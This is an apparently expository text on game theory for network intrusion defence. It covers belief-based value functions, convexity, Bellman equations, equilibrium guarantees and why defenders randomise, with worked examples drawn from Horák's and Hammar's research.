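The guarantee does depend on $T$ and $R$. Suppose the network has more users than the modeller thought, and high counts occur in 30% of stages without an intrusion instead of 10%. If the attacker starts with probability 1/9, the correct belief after a high count is 1/3 instead of 0.60. The defender does not know this and still resets after two thirds of high counts. An attacker who stays out gains $0.3\times\tfrac23\times6=1.2$ from needless resets, and the defender's expected reward falls to −1.12. The attacker could not have pushed it below −0.4 in the game the defender thought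 it was playing.

Hammar and colleagues study a defender who must discover such errors during the contest. In their game, the attacker tries to take over up to $N$ servers, one at a time. The defender sees a weighted count of alerts and can recover all the servers at once, which disrupts service to legitimate users. The longer the defender waits, the more it loses for each compromised server.

The defender may be uncertain about the numbers $\theta$ that describe the game, such as the attacker's chance of success or the number of users, and about how many steps ahead the attacker plans. The numbers in $\theta$ may change over time. For each of these two unknowns, the defender has a list of candidates, which Hammar and colleagues call conjectures, and a probability for each candidate. The correct $\theta$ may not be on the list. The attacker knows the defender's conjectures.

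#### How the conjectures change

After each observation, the defender updates the probability $\rho$ of each candidate by Bayes' rule:

$$\rho_t(\theta)\ \propto\ \Pr(o_t\mid\theta,b_{t-1})\,\rho_{t-1}(\theta).$$

A candidate gains probability if it made the latest observation more likely than the other candidates did. The defender updates its belief about the attacker's planning horizon with a similar formula. The defender cannot see how the attacker plans, but attackers with different horizons strike at different times and so produce different patterns of alerts.

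In the earlier example, suppose the defender considers $q=0.2$ and $q=0$ equally likely. A high count has probability 0.24 if $q=0.2$ and 0.15 if $q=0$, so after one high count the probability that $q=0.2$ rises to $0.24/0.39$, or about 62%. The defender's belief in an intrusion, averaged over the two values of $q$, is 0.58.

The method of Hammar and colleagues does not average. At each step, the defender draws one candidate for the game and one for the attacker's horizon, according to their current probabilities, and proceeds as if both were true:

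1. It updates its belief about the state, using the attacker strategy it conjectured at the previous step.
2. It works out what an attacker with the conjectured horizon would do next. This attacker looks that many steps ahead and assumes a fixed "base" strategy after that.
3. It chooses its own action by looking a limited number of steps ahead in the same way.

The base strategies prevent circular reasoning. Each player improves on a known starting point by a limited amount of planning, so the defender can compute an attacker strategy without first finding an equilibrium. But the resulting defence targets a particular attacker and no longer comes with a guarantee against every attacker in the model.

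#### What the theorems cover

Hammar and colleagues prove that, in the conjectured game and against the conjectured opponent, planning ahead never does worse than the base strategy. If the conjectures correctly predict the game for the next $\ell$ steps, the gap between the defender's expected cost and that of a best response is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{\ell}}{1-\gamma}$$

times the gap for the base strategy. This bound is weak for short horizons and patient players. With $\gamma=0.9$, it does not even show an improvement until the defender looks 29 steps ahead, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. With $\gamma=0.5$, three steps are enough to halve the gap.

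A second theorem states that if the true $\theta$ stays fixed, and under some technical conditions, the defender's probabilities concentrate over time on the candidates that best fit the observations. Fit is measured by the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an observation and the probability that the candidate gave it. The true $\theta$ fits perfectly if it is among the candidates. If it isn't, the defender settles on the closest candidates, which may still lead to poor decisions. Closeness here means how well a candidate predicts alerts, and two candidates that predict alerts equally well can differ on how much damage an intrusion does.

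Hammar and colleagues call a stable outcome of this process a Berk-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player does as well as their planning horizon and conjectures allow, and the conjectures are the best fits to the observations that this behaviour produces. If the process converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. If the players' predictions are correct and their planning horizons are unlimited, it is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Hammar and colleagues do not prove that the process always converges, and they give an example in which the beliefs never settle into a stable pattern.

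#### What happened in the experiments

The experiments used a network of 64 servers, with alert statistics from an emulated copy of it. In one scenario, the defender knew the game but not whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead. The attacker planned one step ahead, and the defender's probabilities settled on this after 5 time steps. In another, the defender did not know whether 12 or 9 users were active, and it settled on the correct number, 12, after 18 time steps. When the number of users changed at every time step, the conjectures never settled, as expected, since the theorem requires a fixed $\theta$. In both scenarios, the defender's cost rose with the error in its conjecture.

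Longer lists of candidates slowed the method down:

| Method | Time to converge |
|---|---|
| Adaptive conjectures, 2 horizons, 1 model | 6.7 minutes |
| Adaptive conjectures, 8 horizons, 1 model | 137.3 minutes |
| Adaptive conjectures, 1 horizon, 192 models | 29.9 minutes |
| Adaptive conjectures, 4 horizons, 192 models | 194.6 minutes |
| Neural fictitious self-play | about 919 minutes |
| Fictitious play | about 4,800 minutes |
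| The 2017 algorithm for one-sided games | did not converge |

The last three methods search for an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the two with reported times came close to converging but did not. Hammar and colleagues warn against comparing their own method directly with these, because it searches for a different kind of solution and assumes players whose planning is limited. Their method is faster largely because it solves an easier problem.

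The final experiment compared the method with Snort, a widely used intrusion detection and prevention system, on the emulated network. The defender could block the address behind each alert. Halfway through, at step 50, the alert statistics changed:

| Source of traffic | Period | No alert | Medium priority | High priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Before step 50 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
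| Attacker | Before step 50 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Ordinary user | From step 50 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Attacker | From step 50 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Before the change, an attacker was three times as likely as a user to trigger a medium-priority alert, and afterwards only a third as likely. The alert changed from evidence of an attack to evidence against one, so no fixed rule for medium-priority alerts could be right throughout.

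Hammar and colleagues ran Snort with two such rules. Blocking on high-priority alerts spared more users, and blocking on medium-priority alerts stopped more attacks. The adaptive method was among the best on both measures. However, this was a fairly easy test of learning, because both sets of statistics were on the defender's list of candidates from the start and the attacker struck at every step without reacting to the defender. An attacker who understood the method might try to trigger misleading alerts early on to steer the defender towards the wrong candidate, but the experiment did not include such an attacker.

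### Defences that keep no belief

Many automated defences do not track a belief. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, which means training a neural network by trial and error, usually in a simulator. They found that 20 papers clearly treated a partly hidden situation as if the network could see all of it, and another 20 did so to a lesser degree. Eight of those 40 papers acknowledged the problem but did nothing about it. The remaining 26 of the 66 either dealt with the problem or studied tasks where it does not arise.

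Two reviewers assessed each paper separately and gave doubtful cases the milder verdict, so the count is probably not inflated. The count does not cover research on games like those in the previous sections, because the review excluded purely game-theoretic work and systems with several learning agents. It covers attack tools and software testing as well as defence.

One of the review's own experiments used a tool that searches websites for flaws. The tool's description of its situation gave several inputs the same code, so its neural network could not distinguish them. McFadden and colleagues gave each input its own code, which increased the description from 47 numbers to 53. The average share of known flaws that the tool found over 20 training runs rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. The 95% confidence intervals, 59 to 91% and 77 to 94%, overlap considerably, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.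 The researchers could also restore the missing information because the tool's design had hidden it by accident, whereas a defender cannot remove its uncertainty about an intruder by describing the alerts more carefully.

For cases like that, McFadden and colleagues recommend giving the neural network several recent observations at once, or a memory that it learns to use. Either can stand in for a belief, but the result still depends on the attacker's strategy. In MiniCAGE, a simulated computer network that the review uses for other experiments, the attacker either heads straight for the critical server or tries to take over the whole network on the way, following a fixed plan in each case. A defender with a memory that trains only against those two attackers will learn to interpret alerts as if every intruder were one of them. Its assumption about $\pi_2$ is then stored in the neural network's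 weights, where it is much harder to inspect or change than a number in a formula.

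## The value of the game at each belief

How much a defender can guarantee depends on its strategy and its starting belief. The value function gives the best guarantee for each starting belief. In one-sided games, this function has a simple shape that can be seen even when the defender makes a single decision against a passive opponent.

### Block or wait

Suppose an intrusion is under way with probability $p$, and the defender must either block or wait. Blocking costs 1 if there is no intrusion and nothing if there is one. Waiting costs nothing if there is no intrusion and 4 if there is. The attacker has no choice to make. The defender's rewards are:

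| | No intrusion | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Block | −1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | −4 |

Each row is an alpha-vector, a list with one number per state that gives what the defender can count on from that state. Averaging the numbers in a row gives the expected reward at any belief: $-(1-p)$ for blocking and $-4p$ for waiting. The defender picks the better of the two:

$$V(p)=\max\{-(1-p),\,-4p\}.$$

| Probability of an intrusion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
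|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | −1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −2 | −4 |
| Value | 0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 |

Plotted against $p$, the two choices are straight lines that cross at $p=0.2$. The value at each belief is the higher of the two lines, so its graph is a lopsided V that drops steeply from 0 to −0.8 and then climbs slowly back to 0.

The worst belief for the defender is therefore 20%, where blocking and not blocking both lose 0.8 on average. Because the defender loses four times as much by missing an intrusion as by blocking needlessly, it should block at 50%, and its average loss there is only 0.5. It loses nothing at either end of the graph, where it knows the state, so all of the loss comes from uncertainty. A test that always revealed the state would therefore be worth 0.8 at a belief of 20%.

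An attacker who could choose how often to intrude would pick the lowest point and intrude 20% of the time. The defender could respond by blocking with probability 0.8, which yields −0.8 on average whether or not there is an intrusion. On the graph, this mixed strategy is a horizontal line that touches the bottom of the V.

### What one strategy guarantees

In a longer game, a defender strategy $\sigma_1$ is a complete rule for responding to observations. Horák defines its value at a belief $b$ as its expected total reward against a best-responding attacker:

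$$\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(b)=\inf_{\sigma_2}\ \mathbb{E}_{b,\sigma_1,\sigma_2}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2r_3+\dots\big].$$

Here "inf" means the lowest total that the attacker can reach or come arbitrarily close to. This value is linear in the belief, as the lines for blocking and waiting were. The proof has three steps:

1. For any pair of strategies, the expected total is an average of the totals from each starting state, weighted by $b(s)$.
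2. The attacker sees the starting state before acting, so an attacker strategy contains a separate plan for each one. Changing the plan for one starting state has no effect on the total from another.
3. The attacker can therefore minimise each total separately, and the best plan for a state does not depend on how likely the defender thought that state was.

The lowest average is then the average of the lowest totals:

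$$\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(b)=\sum_s b(s)\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(s),$$

where $\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(s)$ is the guarantee when the game certainly starts in $s$. These numbers are the strategy's alpha-vector. In a game with 100 states, 100 numbers give the strategy's guarantee at every belief.

The second step fails if the attacker does not see the state. In the earlier game, one of two servers has a flaw, and the defender loses 6 from an attack on it if it is the database and 2 if it is the web server. The defender watches the database 75% of the time. If the attacker knows which server is flawed, the defender loses 1.5 on average in either case, so the strategy's value is −1.5 at every belief. An attacker who doesn't know has to pick one target for both cases. If the database is the flawed server with probability $b$, the defender's expected loss is $1.5b$ from an attack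 on the database and $1.5(1-b)$ from an attack on the web server, and the attacker picks the target with the larger loss. The strategy's value is then −1.5 at $b=0$ and $b=1$ but −0.75 at $b=0.5$, so its graph has a peak instead of being a straight line.

When both sides have private information, one defender strategy therefore generally needs a set of linear functions. Escudie and colleagues build the value function of a general POSG from a collection of such sets. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* recovers a single linear function for each strategy, but only on a much larger space of beliefs that is hard to represent.

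### The best guarantee at each belief

The value function takes the best strategy at each belief:

$$V^*(b)=\sup_{\sigma_1}\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(b),$$

where "sup" is the highest guarantee that the defender can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Because discounted games have a value, $V^*(b)$ is also the total to which the attacker can hold the defender.

The function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Let $b=\lambda b_1+(1-\lambda)b_2$ be a mixture of two beliefs. By linearity, every strategy satisfies

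$$\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(b)=\lambda\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(b_1)+(1-\lambda)\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(b_2)\le\lambda V^*(b_1)+(1-\lambda)V^*(b_2).$$

No strategy can achieve more than the right-hand side at $b$, so $V^*(b)$ cannot exceed it. Only the left-hand equality requires the attacker to have full information.

In practical terms, convexity means that a free hint about the state cannot lower the defender's guarantee. Suppose the defender in the block-or-wait game first sees whether an alert sounds, which happens with probability 0.8 during an intrusion and 0.2 otherwise. Starting from 20%, the belief rises to 50% after an alert and falls to about 6% after silence. An alert sounds 32% of the time, so the defender's average reward is

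$$0.32\times(-0.5)+0.68\times(-0.235)\approx-0.32,$$

compared with −0.8 without the alert. The same alert is worth nothing to a defender who starts at 1%. An alert would raise that belief only to about 4%, and the defender would still wait. Evidence has value only if it can change the decision, which on the graph means moving the belief past the point where the lines cross.

The attacker's full information matters here too, because a fully informed attacker learns nothing from a hint about the state. In the game with the flawed server, a public announcement of which server is flawed would also help an attacker who didn't already know. If the defender kept watching the database 75% of the time, its reward at even odds would fall from −0.75 to −1.5. A defender who could change strategy would still gain from the announcement by always watching the flawed server, but the proof above doesn't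 guarantee this for every game in which the attacker lacks full information.

Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, show how much of this result holds when both players have private information and the game has a fixed last stage. The value is convex in the probabilities of what the minimiser might privately know, provided that the probabilities of what the maximiser might know, given what the minimiser knows, stay fixed. It is also concave in the probabilities of what the maximiser might privately know, under a separate condition. In a one-sided game, the attacker knows everything the defender knows except the defender's current action, so only the convexity result matters and its condition always holds.

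The same two steps, linearity and then convexity, also work for one-sided games with continuous states, as *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) shows.

### How fast the value can change

If the lowest and highest possible rewards in a stage are $\underline r$ and $\overline r$, every discounted total lies between

$$L=\frac{\underline r}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad U=\frac{\overline r}{1-\gamma}.$$

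All the numbers in a strategy's alpha-vector lie in this range as well. Changing the belief from $b$ to $b'$ moves some probability from some states to others, and the amount moved is half of $\|b-b'\|_1=\sum_s|b(s)-b'(s)|$. Moving one unit of probability changes the expected total by at most $U-L$, so

$$|\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(b)-\operatorname{val}^{\sigma_1}(b')|\le\frac{U-L}{2}\,\|b-b'\|_1.$$

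A function with such a limit on its steepness is Lipschitz continuous. The value function has the same limit. A strategy that is optimal at $b$ loses at most this amount at $b'$, so the value at $b'$ is at most this amount below the value at $b$, and the same argument works with $b$ and $b'$ swapped. Lipschitz continuity depends less on the attacker's information than convexity does, because even if a strategy's value were the lowest of several lines, it could not change faster than the steepest of them.

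Suppose rewards lie between −4 and 0 in a two-state game with $\gamma=0.9$, so that $L=-40$ and $U=0$. If the probability of an intrusion rises from 10% to 12%, the value changes by at most $0.02\times40=0.8$. A defender who prepares for 10% when the correct figure is 12% is at most 1.6 below the best guarantee, because its strategy may do up to 0.8 worse than planned and the best guarantee may be up to 0.8 higher.

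When Horák and colleagues first stated this property in 2017, they limited the change in value to $U-L$ per unit of Euclidean distance between beliefs. That limit can fail in games with more than four states. Suppose there are 16 permanent states, of which eight always yield the highest reward and eight the lowest. A belief spread evenly over the first eight differs in value by $U-L$ from one spread evenly over the other eight. The Euclidean distance between them is only 0.5, so the 2017 limit would allow only half that difference. The version above, from Horák's thesis, allows the full difference. The correction matters because the algorithm uses the limit to infer values at beliefs it has not examined.

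### One stage at a time

The definition of $V^*$ compares all possible strategies, which is as hard as solving the game. Horák and colleagues instead divide a strategy into a distribution $\pi_1$ over the defender's first action and a follow-up strategy for each pair of action and observation. If the follow-up after $a_1$ and $o$ has alpha-vector $\alpha_{a_1,o}$, the whole strategy guarantees the following from state $s$:

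$$\alpha(s)=\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1)\Big[R(s,a_1,a_2)+\gamma\sum_{o,s'}T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,\alpha_{a_1,o}(s')\Big].$$

This formula uses the attacker's information in two places. The attacker can choose a different $a_2$ for each $s$. At the next stage, they also see $a_1$, $o$ and $s'$, so they know which follow-up they face and from which state. Their best response then holds the defender to exactly $\alpha_{a_1,o}(s')$.

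Choosing the best first action and the best follow-ups leads to the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(b)=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V^*(b')\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the current stage, and $b'$ is the defender's belief after the stage, computed with the update formula that includes the attacker's stage strategy $\pi_2$. The expectation is over the state, both actions and the observation, and it is the payoff of the stage game, a one-round game played at belief $b$. Unlike in Shapley's equation, the attacker's choice also affects what the defender will learn.

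The equation calculates $b'$ from the attacker's actual $\pi_2$, which a real defender does not know. Horák and colleagues prove that the defender can do just as well without this knowledge, by fixing a suitable follow-up strategy in advance for each action and observation. The proof uses Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of the minimax theorem to exchange the order in which the attacker chooses $\pi_2$ and the defender chooses the follow-ups.

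#### An attacker who can enter first

Adding one stage before the block-or-wait decision shows how the equation works. In the new stage, the defender does nothing and all rewards are zero. An attacker who is already inside stays there, and one who is outside can enter or stay out. The defender then sees whether an alert sounds, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and chooses whether to block. The discount factor is 0.9.

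Let $m$ be the probability of an intrusion after the attacker's choice. The expected value of the next stage is

$$\max\{-0.2(1-m),\,-3.2m\}+\max\{-0.8(1-m),\,-0.8m\}.$$

The first term is the probability of an alert multiplied by the value at the belief that follows, and the second is the same product for silence. Blocking is better after an alert if $m$ is above about 6%, but after silence only if $m$ is above 50%. The sum falls until $m=0.5$, where it is −0.5, then rises.

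If the defender's initial belief $b$ is 50% or less, the attacker enters just often enough to bring the total to 50%. If $b$ is higher, the attacker does best to stay out, in the hope that the defender blocks for nothing. After discounting, the value of the two-stage game is

$$V(b)=\max\{-0.45,\,-0.9(1-b)\}.$$

A defender who is certain that the network is clean can therefore guarantee no more than one who thinks an intrusion is as likely as not. Against a passive opponent, the same certainty would prevent any loss. The alert still helps, because without it the attacker could raise the probability of an intrusion to 20% and limit a defender who started out certain to $0.9\times(-0.8)=-0.72$.

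The defender can guarantee a value of −0.45 from either starting state by blocking after every alert and 37.5% of the time after silence, so the value of this strategy doesn't depend on the belief. Always blocking is better when the defender believes the probability of an intrusion is above 50%. Its alpha-vector is −0.9 for a clean network and 0 for an intrusion.

### Why the minimax theorem applies

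The Bellman equation gives the same answer if the attacker's minimum comes before the defender's maximum. The stage game therefore has a value and an equilibrium, even though its payoff includes the value of a future belief as well as a table of numbers. A general form of von Neumann's theorem covers such games if each player can mix any two of their stage strategies and the payoff is continuous, concave in the maximiser's strategy and convex in the minimiser's.

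The payoff is linear in the defender's probabilities, so it has the first of these two shapes. Raising $\pi_1(a_1)$ makes the defender take $a_1$ more often but does not change the belief that follows, because $\pi_1(a_1)$ cancels in Bayes' rule.

The attacker's probabilities do change the next belief, so the payoff is usually not linear in them. After the defender takes $a_1$, the contribution of an observation $o$ is its probability multiplied by $V(b')$. If $V$ is the highest of a set of alpha-vectors, this product equals

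$$\sup_{\alpha}\ \sum_{s,a_2,s'}b(s)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(o,s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,\alpha(s').$$

The probability of the observation cancels with the denominator of the belief update. For each $\alpha$, the remaining expression is linear in $\pi_2$, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The minimax theorem applies because the value function is convex, which depends on the attacker seeing the state.

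To interpret this convexity, suppose the attacker secretly flips a coin to choose between two plans for the stage. Against any fixed $\pi_1$, the defender's payoff is at most the average of what it would get if it knew the attacker's plan. In the two-stage example, the defender gets −0.45 when the attacker flips a coin between entering and staying out, but it would lose nothing if it knew the result.

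### Why repetition leads to one answer

The Bellman equation has $V^*$ on both sides, so it does not give $V^*$ directly. Let $HV$ be the function obtained by solving the stage game at every belief with $V$ as the value of the next belief. The equation is then $V^*=HV^*$.

One half of this follows from the division of strategies above, since every strategy consists of a first stage and follow-ups. For the other half, solving the stage game may require a mixture of several follow-up strategies. The defender can draw one of them at random and keep the draw secret. This mixture guarantees at least the average of their guarantees, because the defender would get that average even if the attacker learned the draw. The guarantee can be much better than the average. In the original two-server game, the guarantees of the two fixed choices average −3 when weighted by probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, but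 mixing the choices with those probabilities guarantees −1.5.

Starting from a guess and applying $H$ repeatedly leads to $V^*$ because $H$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two convex guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $C$ at every belief. For any fixed pair of stage strategies, the two stage games have the same immediate reward, and their discounted future values differ by at most $\gamma C$. If no payoff differs by more than $\gamma C$, the best guarantees cannot differ by more than that either. Therefore

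$$\max_b|HV(b)-HW(b)|\le\gamma\max_b|V(b)-W(b)|.$$

The same reasoning works when both players see the state, because averaging over what happens next and taking the max-min cannot widen the largest gap between two estimates of the value function, and discounting shrinks it. *Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games* (2026) uses this argument for a contest between a persistent intruder and a defender who keeps reconfiguring the network.

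The solution is unique because two solutions that differed by $C$ would also have to differ by at most $\gamma C$, which is possible only if $C=0$. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated application of $H$ converges to this solution from any continuous convex guess. After $t$ rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^t$ times the original error. Horák and Bošanský give this bound as $\gamma^t$ for their pursuit games, where the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 rounds with $\gamma=0.9$, 90 rounds with $\gamma=0.95$ and 459 rounds with $\gamma=0.99$.

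The calculation is harder than these counts suggest because each round covers infinitely many beliefs. If $V$ is the highest of finitely many alpha-vectors, $HV$ is too, so a computer can in principle store each round's result exactly. But the list of alpha-vectors can become very long, and Horák and colleagues expect exact calculation to work only for very small games. Their practical algorithm uses upper and lower bounds on $V^*$ instead.

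## What a Nash equilibrium gives the defender

The value function gives the most that the defender can guarantee from each belief, but the defender also needs a strategy that achieves it. In a zero-sum game, the defender can use its strategy from a Nash equilibrium, which is how game theorists usually present the solution of a game. An equilibrium strategy only has to be a best response to the attacker's equilibrium strategy, but here it also guarantees the value against every other attacker strategy.

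### Equilibrium and guarantee

Suppose that $\sigma_1^*$ and $\sigma_2^*$ form an equilibrium. The attacker's strategy is a best response, so no other attacker strategy would push the defender's expected total $u$ any lower. The defender's strategy is also a best response, so no other defender strategy would raise it:

$$\max_{\sigma_1}u(\sigma_1,\sigma_2^*)=u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)=\min_{\sigma_2}u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2).$$

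The right-hand equality means that $\sigma_1^*$ guarantees the defender at least $u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ whatever the attacker does. The left-hand equality means that no defender strategy can guarantee more, since the attacker could answer with $\sigma_2^*$. So $u(\sigma_1^*,\sigma_2^*)$ is the value of the game. Conversely, if a defender strategy guarantees the value and an attacker strategy prevents the defender from getting more, the two together produce exactly the value, and neither player can gain by switching.

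All equilibria of the game therefore have the same value. They are also interchangeable, meaning that the defender's half of one equilibrium and the attacker's half of another form an equilibrium too, so the defender never has to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. Outside zero-sum games, equilibria are often not interchangeable. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

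The defender in the two-server game could safely publish its probabilities because the minimum on the right already accounts for the attacker's best reply to $\sigma_1^*$.

### Why the defender has to randomise

Announcing the defender's strategy is harmless only if it leaves the attacker unsure of the defender's next action. The attacker in a one-sided game already knows the defender's history, so if the announced strategy names a single action for each history, the attacker can work out what the defender will do next. Horák contrasts this with teams whose members share one reward. Such a team always has an optimal strategy that doesn't randomise, because no member gains by being unpredictable to the others.

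A six-node network in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* shows how much a predictable defender can lose. An intruder at node A can reach the target through B, through C, or by a longer route through D and E. The intruder may run out of time, so an unguarded short route succeeds with probability 0.80 and the unguarded long route with probability 0.35. The defender can guard one node, which blocks every route through it. The intruder sees which node is guarded and goes round it, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.80 whichever node the defender picks. If the defender instead tossed a coin to choose between guarding B and C, and kept the result secret until the intruder had chosen a route, each short route would succeed with probability 0.40, and the intruder could do no better.

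The paper considers only fixed placements, on the grounds that companies need clear decisions and often find randomised responses hard to implement. In this example, that restriction doubles the intruder's chance of success. Some organisations do randomise. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program to randomise its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The position of a network sensor is probably harder to hide from an intruder who has weeks to look for it.

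*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why secrecy matters more than randomness. The defender places a limited number of sensors on the links of a network, and the attacker chooses routes to valuable targets. If the attacker sees the sensors before choosing, placing them at random gives the defender an average of the results of the possible placements, which cannot be better than the result of the best single placement.

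Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's problem harder. If the sensors are visible, the attacker can find the best route to each target with a standard shortest-path calculation. If the attacker knows only the probability of each placement, finding the best reply is NP-hard, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP. One reason is that a compromise route can be best on average without being best against any single placement. In tests on small networks, the routes that were best against individual placements included a best reply to the mixture in only 54% of cases. The difficulty also affects the defender, which must know the attacker's best reply to know what its own strategy guarantees.

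### Advice, measurement and prediction

In the introduction to his thesis, Horák gives three reasons to use game theory in security: to find defences that an adversary cannot easily exploit, to quantify risks, and to anticipate what the adversary will do. An equilibrium helps much more with some of these than with others.

A Nash equilibrium gives the defender a strategy that provably guarantees the value of the game against every attacker in the model, including one who does not play an equilibrium strategy.

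The value of the game can also serve as a measure of how secure a system is. The defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees this value, and the attacker's prevents any other defence from guaranteeing more. A company can therefore compare two designs, or work out what an extra sensor is worth, without a poor choice of defence skewing the result. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense* gives figures of this general kind for fixed placements. In a demonstration network with 33 nodes, the intruder's chance of reaching a target falls from about 0.375 with one well-chosen protected node to 0.09 with five. If the five nodes are instead chosen to guard the shortest routes, the chance is 0.275.

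Such a figure is only as reliable as the assumptions about what the intruder knows, although these sometimes make little difference. In the same paper's model of a warehouse robot, a few nodes lie on most of the routes, and the best placement of defences is the same whether the intruder sees them, has a rough idea of them or knows nothing about them.

The case for using the equilibrium to predict the attacker's behaviour is much weaker. In the original two-server game, the attacker gets 1.5 on average from either target when the defender plays the equilibrium strategy. The attacker therefore has no reason to attack the database 25% of the time, as the equilibrium prescribes, rather than never or always. The 25% comes from the requirement that the *defender* be unable to gain by switching.

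Predicting what attackers will do would also require them to have goals exactly opposed to the defender's, know the rules of the game and be able to solve it. The mathematics supports a more modest claim, that an attacker who knows the defender's strategy and replies well will avoid any action that does worse than another against it. If real attackers choose the remaining actions in unexpected proportions, that does not mean the defence is failing.

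### How to play an equilibrium strategy

In a POMDP, a decision-maker who has the value function can solve a one-stage problem at the current belief, act on the solution, and repeat this at the next belief. A defender who does the same with the stage game can lose the guarantee, as Horák shows with the game of matching pennies.

The attacker secretly places a coin heads up or tails up. The defender then guesses the face without seeing the coin, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. As a one-sided game, this has two stages, and only the attacker has a real choice in the first and only the defender in the second. (Horák divides the second-stage rewards by $\gamma$ to cancel the discounting.) The value is 0, and each player's only optimal strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

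If the defender assumes that the attacker plays this way, its belief in the second stage is 1/2. Naming heads has the alpha-vector $(1,-1)$, with the heads state first, and naming tails has $(-1,1)$. Both average 0 at a belief of 1/2, and so does any mixture of them. The defender therefore has no reason within the stage game to prefer any choice, and might settle on "always tails". An attacker who knows this will win every time by placing the coin heads up.

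The stage game at a belief of 1/2 treats the coin as if chance had placed it with known odds, so tails is as good as any other choice. In the actual game, the attacker places the coin and can take the defender's rule into account. Interchangeability does not protect the defender, because it applies to complete strategies, and "always tails" is not part of any equilibrium of the full game.

Horák concludes that the belief is not a sufficient statistic for playing the game. The example shows only that the belief does not identify a safe choice among those that look equally good. A safe rule based on the belief does exist here, which is to name each face half the time when the belief is 1/2.

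#### A case where no belief-based rule is safe

A small extension of the game proves the stronger claim. In it, the attacker also chooses between a red coin and a blue coin, and the defender sees the colour. The red coin works as before. With the blue coin, the defender gains an extra 0.5 if the coin is heads up and loses 0.5 if it is tails up, but learns of this only at the end.

The value is still 0, because an attacker who picks the colour and the face at random holds the defender to it. Against that attacker, the correct belief is 1/2 after either colour. But the defender can guarantee 0 only by treating the colours differently. After red, it has to name heads half the time. After blue, it has to name heads a quarter of the time, which gives

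$$\text{heads up: } 0.5+\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac34\right)=0,\qquad \text{tails up: } -0.5+\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\right)=0.$$

A rule based only on the belief must give heads the same probability in both cases. The best such rule gives heads probability 3/8 and guarantees only −0.25.

#### Carrying the guarantee forward

Horák's remedy is for the defender to keep a list of minimum totals alongside its belief. The list is an alpha-vector $\rho$, in which $\rho(s)$ is the least that the rest of the strategy must still gain if the true state is $s$. After a red coin, the minimums are $(0,0)$. After a blue coin, they are $(-0.5,0.5)$, because the defender has already gained 0.5 if the coin is heads up and has to win back 0.5 if it is tails up. The defender can meet both of these minimums only by naming heads a quarter of the time, so the vector contains the information that the belief lacks.

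In a longer game, the defender's plan at each stage is a distribution $\pi_1$ over its actions and a follow-up vector $\alpha_{a_1,o}$ for each action and observation. The formula for a strategy's alpha-vector gives the amount $\alpha(s)$ that the plan guarantees from each state $s$. Among the plans with $\alpha(s)\ge\rho(s)$ for every $s$, the defender picks the one with the highest guarantee at its current belief. It then draws an action from $\pi_1$, sees an observation and takes the matching $\alpha_{a_1,o}$ as its new $\rho$.

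The condition has to hold in each state separately. "Always tails" yields 0 on average at a belief of 1/2, so it would pass a test based only on the average. It fails here because it yields −1 in the heads state, where the defender must get at least 0.

To prove that the method works, Horák supposes that the defender follows it for $K$ stages and then acts at random. Random play may fall as much as $U-L$, the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals, below the total the defender is meant to guarantee. Discounting over the first $K$ stages reduces this shortfall to at most $\gamma^K(U-L)$. With $U-L=40$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is about 0.001 after 100 stages, and it approaches zero as $K$ grows. The proof requires a set of alpha-vectors in which the defender can guarantee the values each vector gives by playing one stage and then moving to others in the set or averages of them.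 Horák's algorithm always produces such a set, even if it stops early.

The idea comes from computer poker, where a program that recalculates its strategy mid-hand has the same problem. It preserves an advantage that Horák and Bošanský found earlier in pursuit games, where a player can represent a strategy through value functions instead of writing out a response to every history. The defender has to remember a belief and one vector, and neither grows with the length of the game.

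The attacker can choose their actions using only the belief, which they can calculate correctly at every stage because they know how they have been choosing their actions. Horák proves that if the attacker solves the stage game anew at each stage, using a suitable upper bound on the value function, the defender can expect to get no more than that bound.

### Weak attackers

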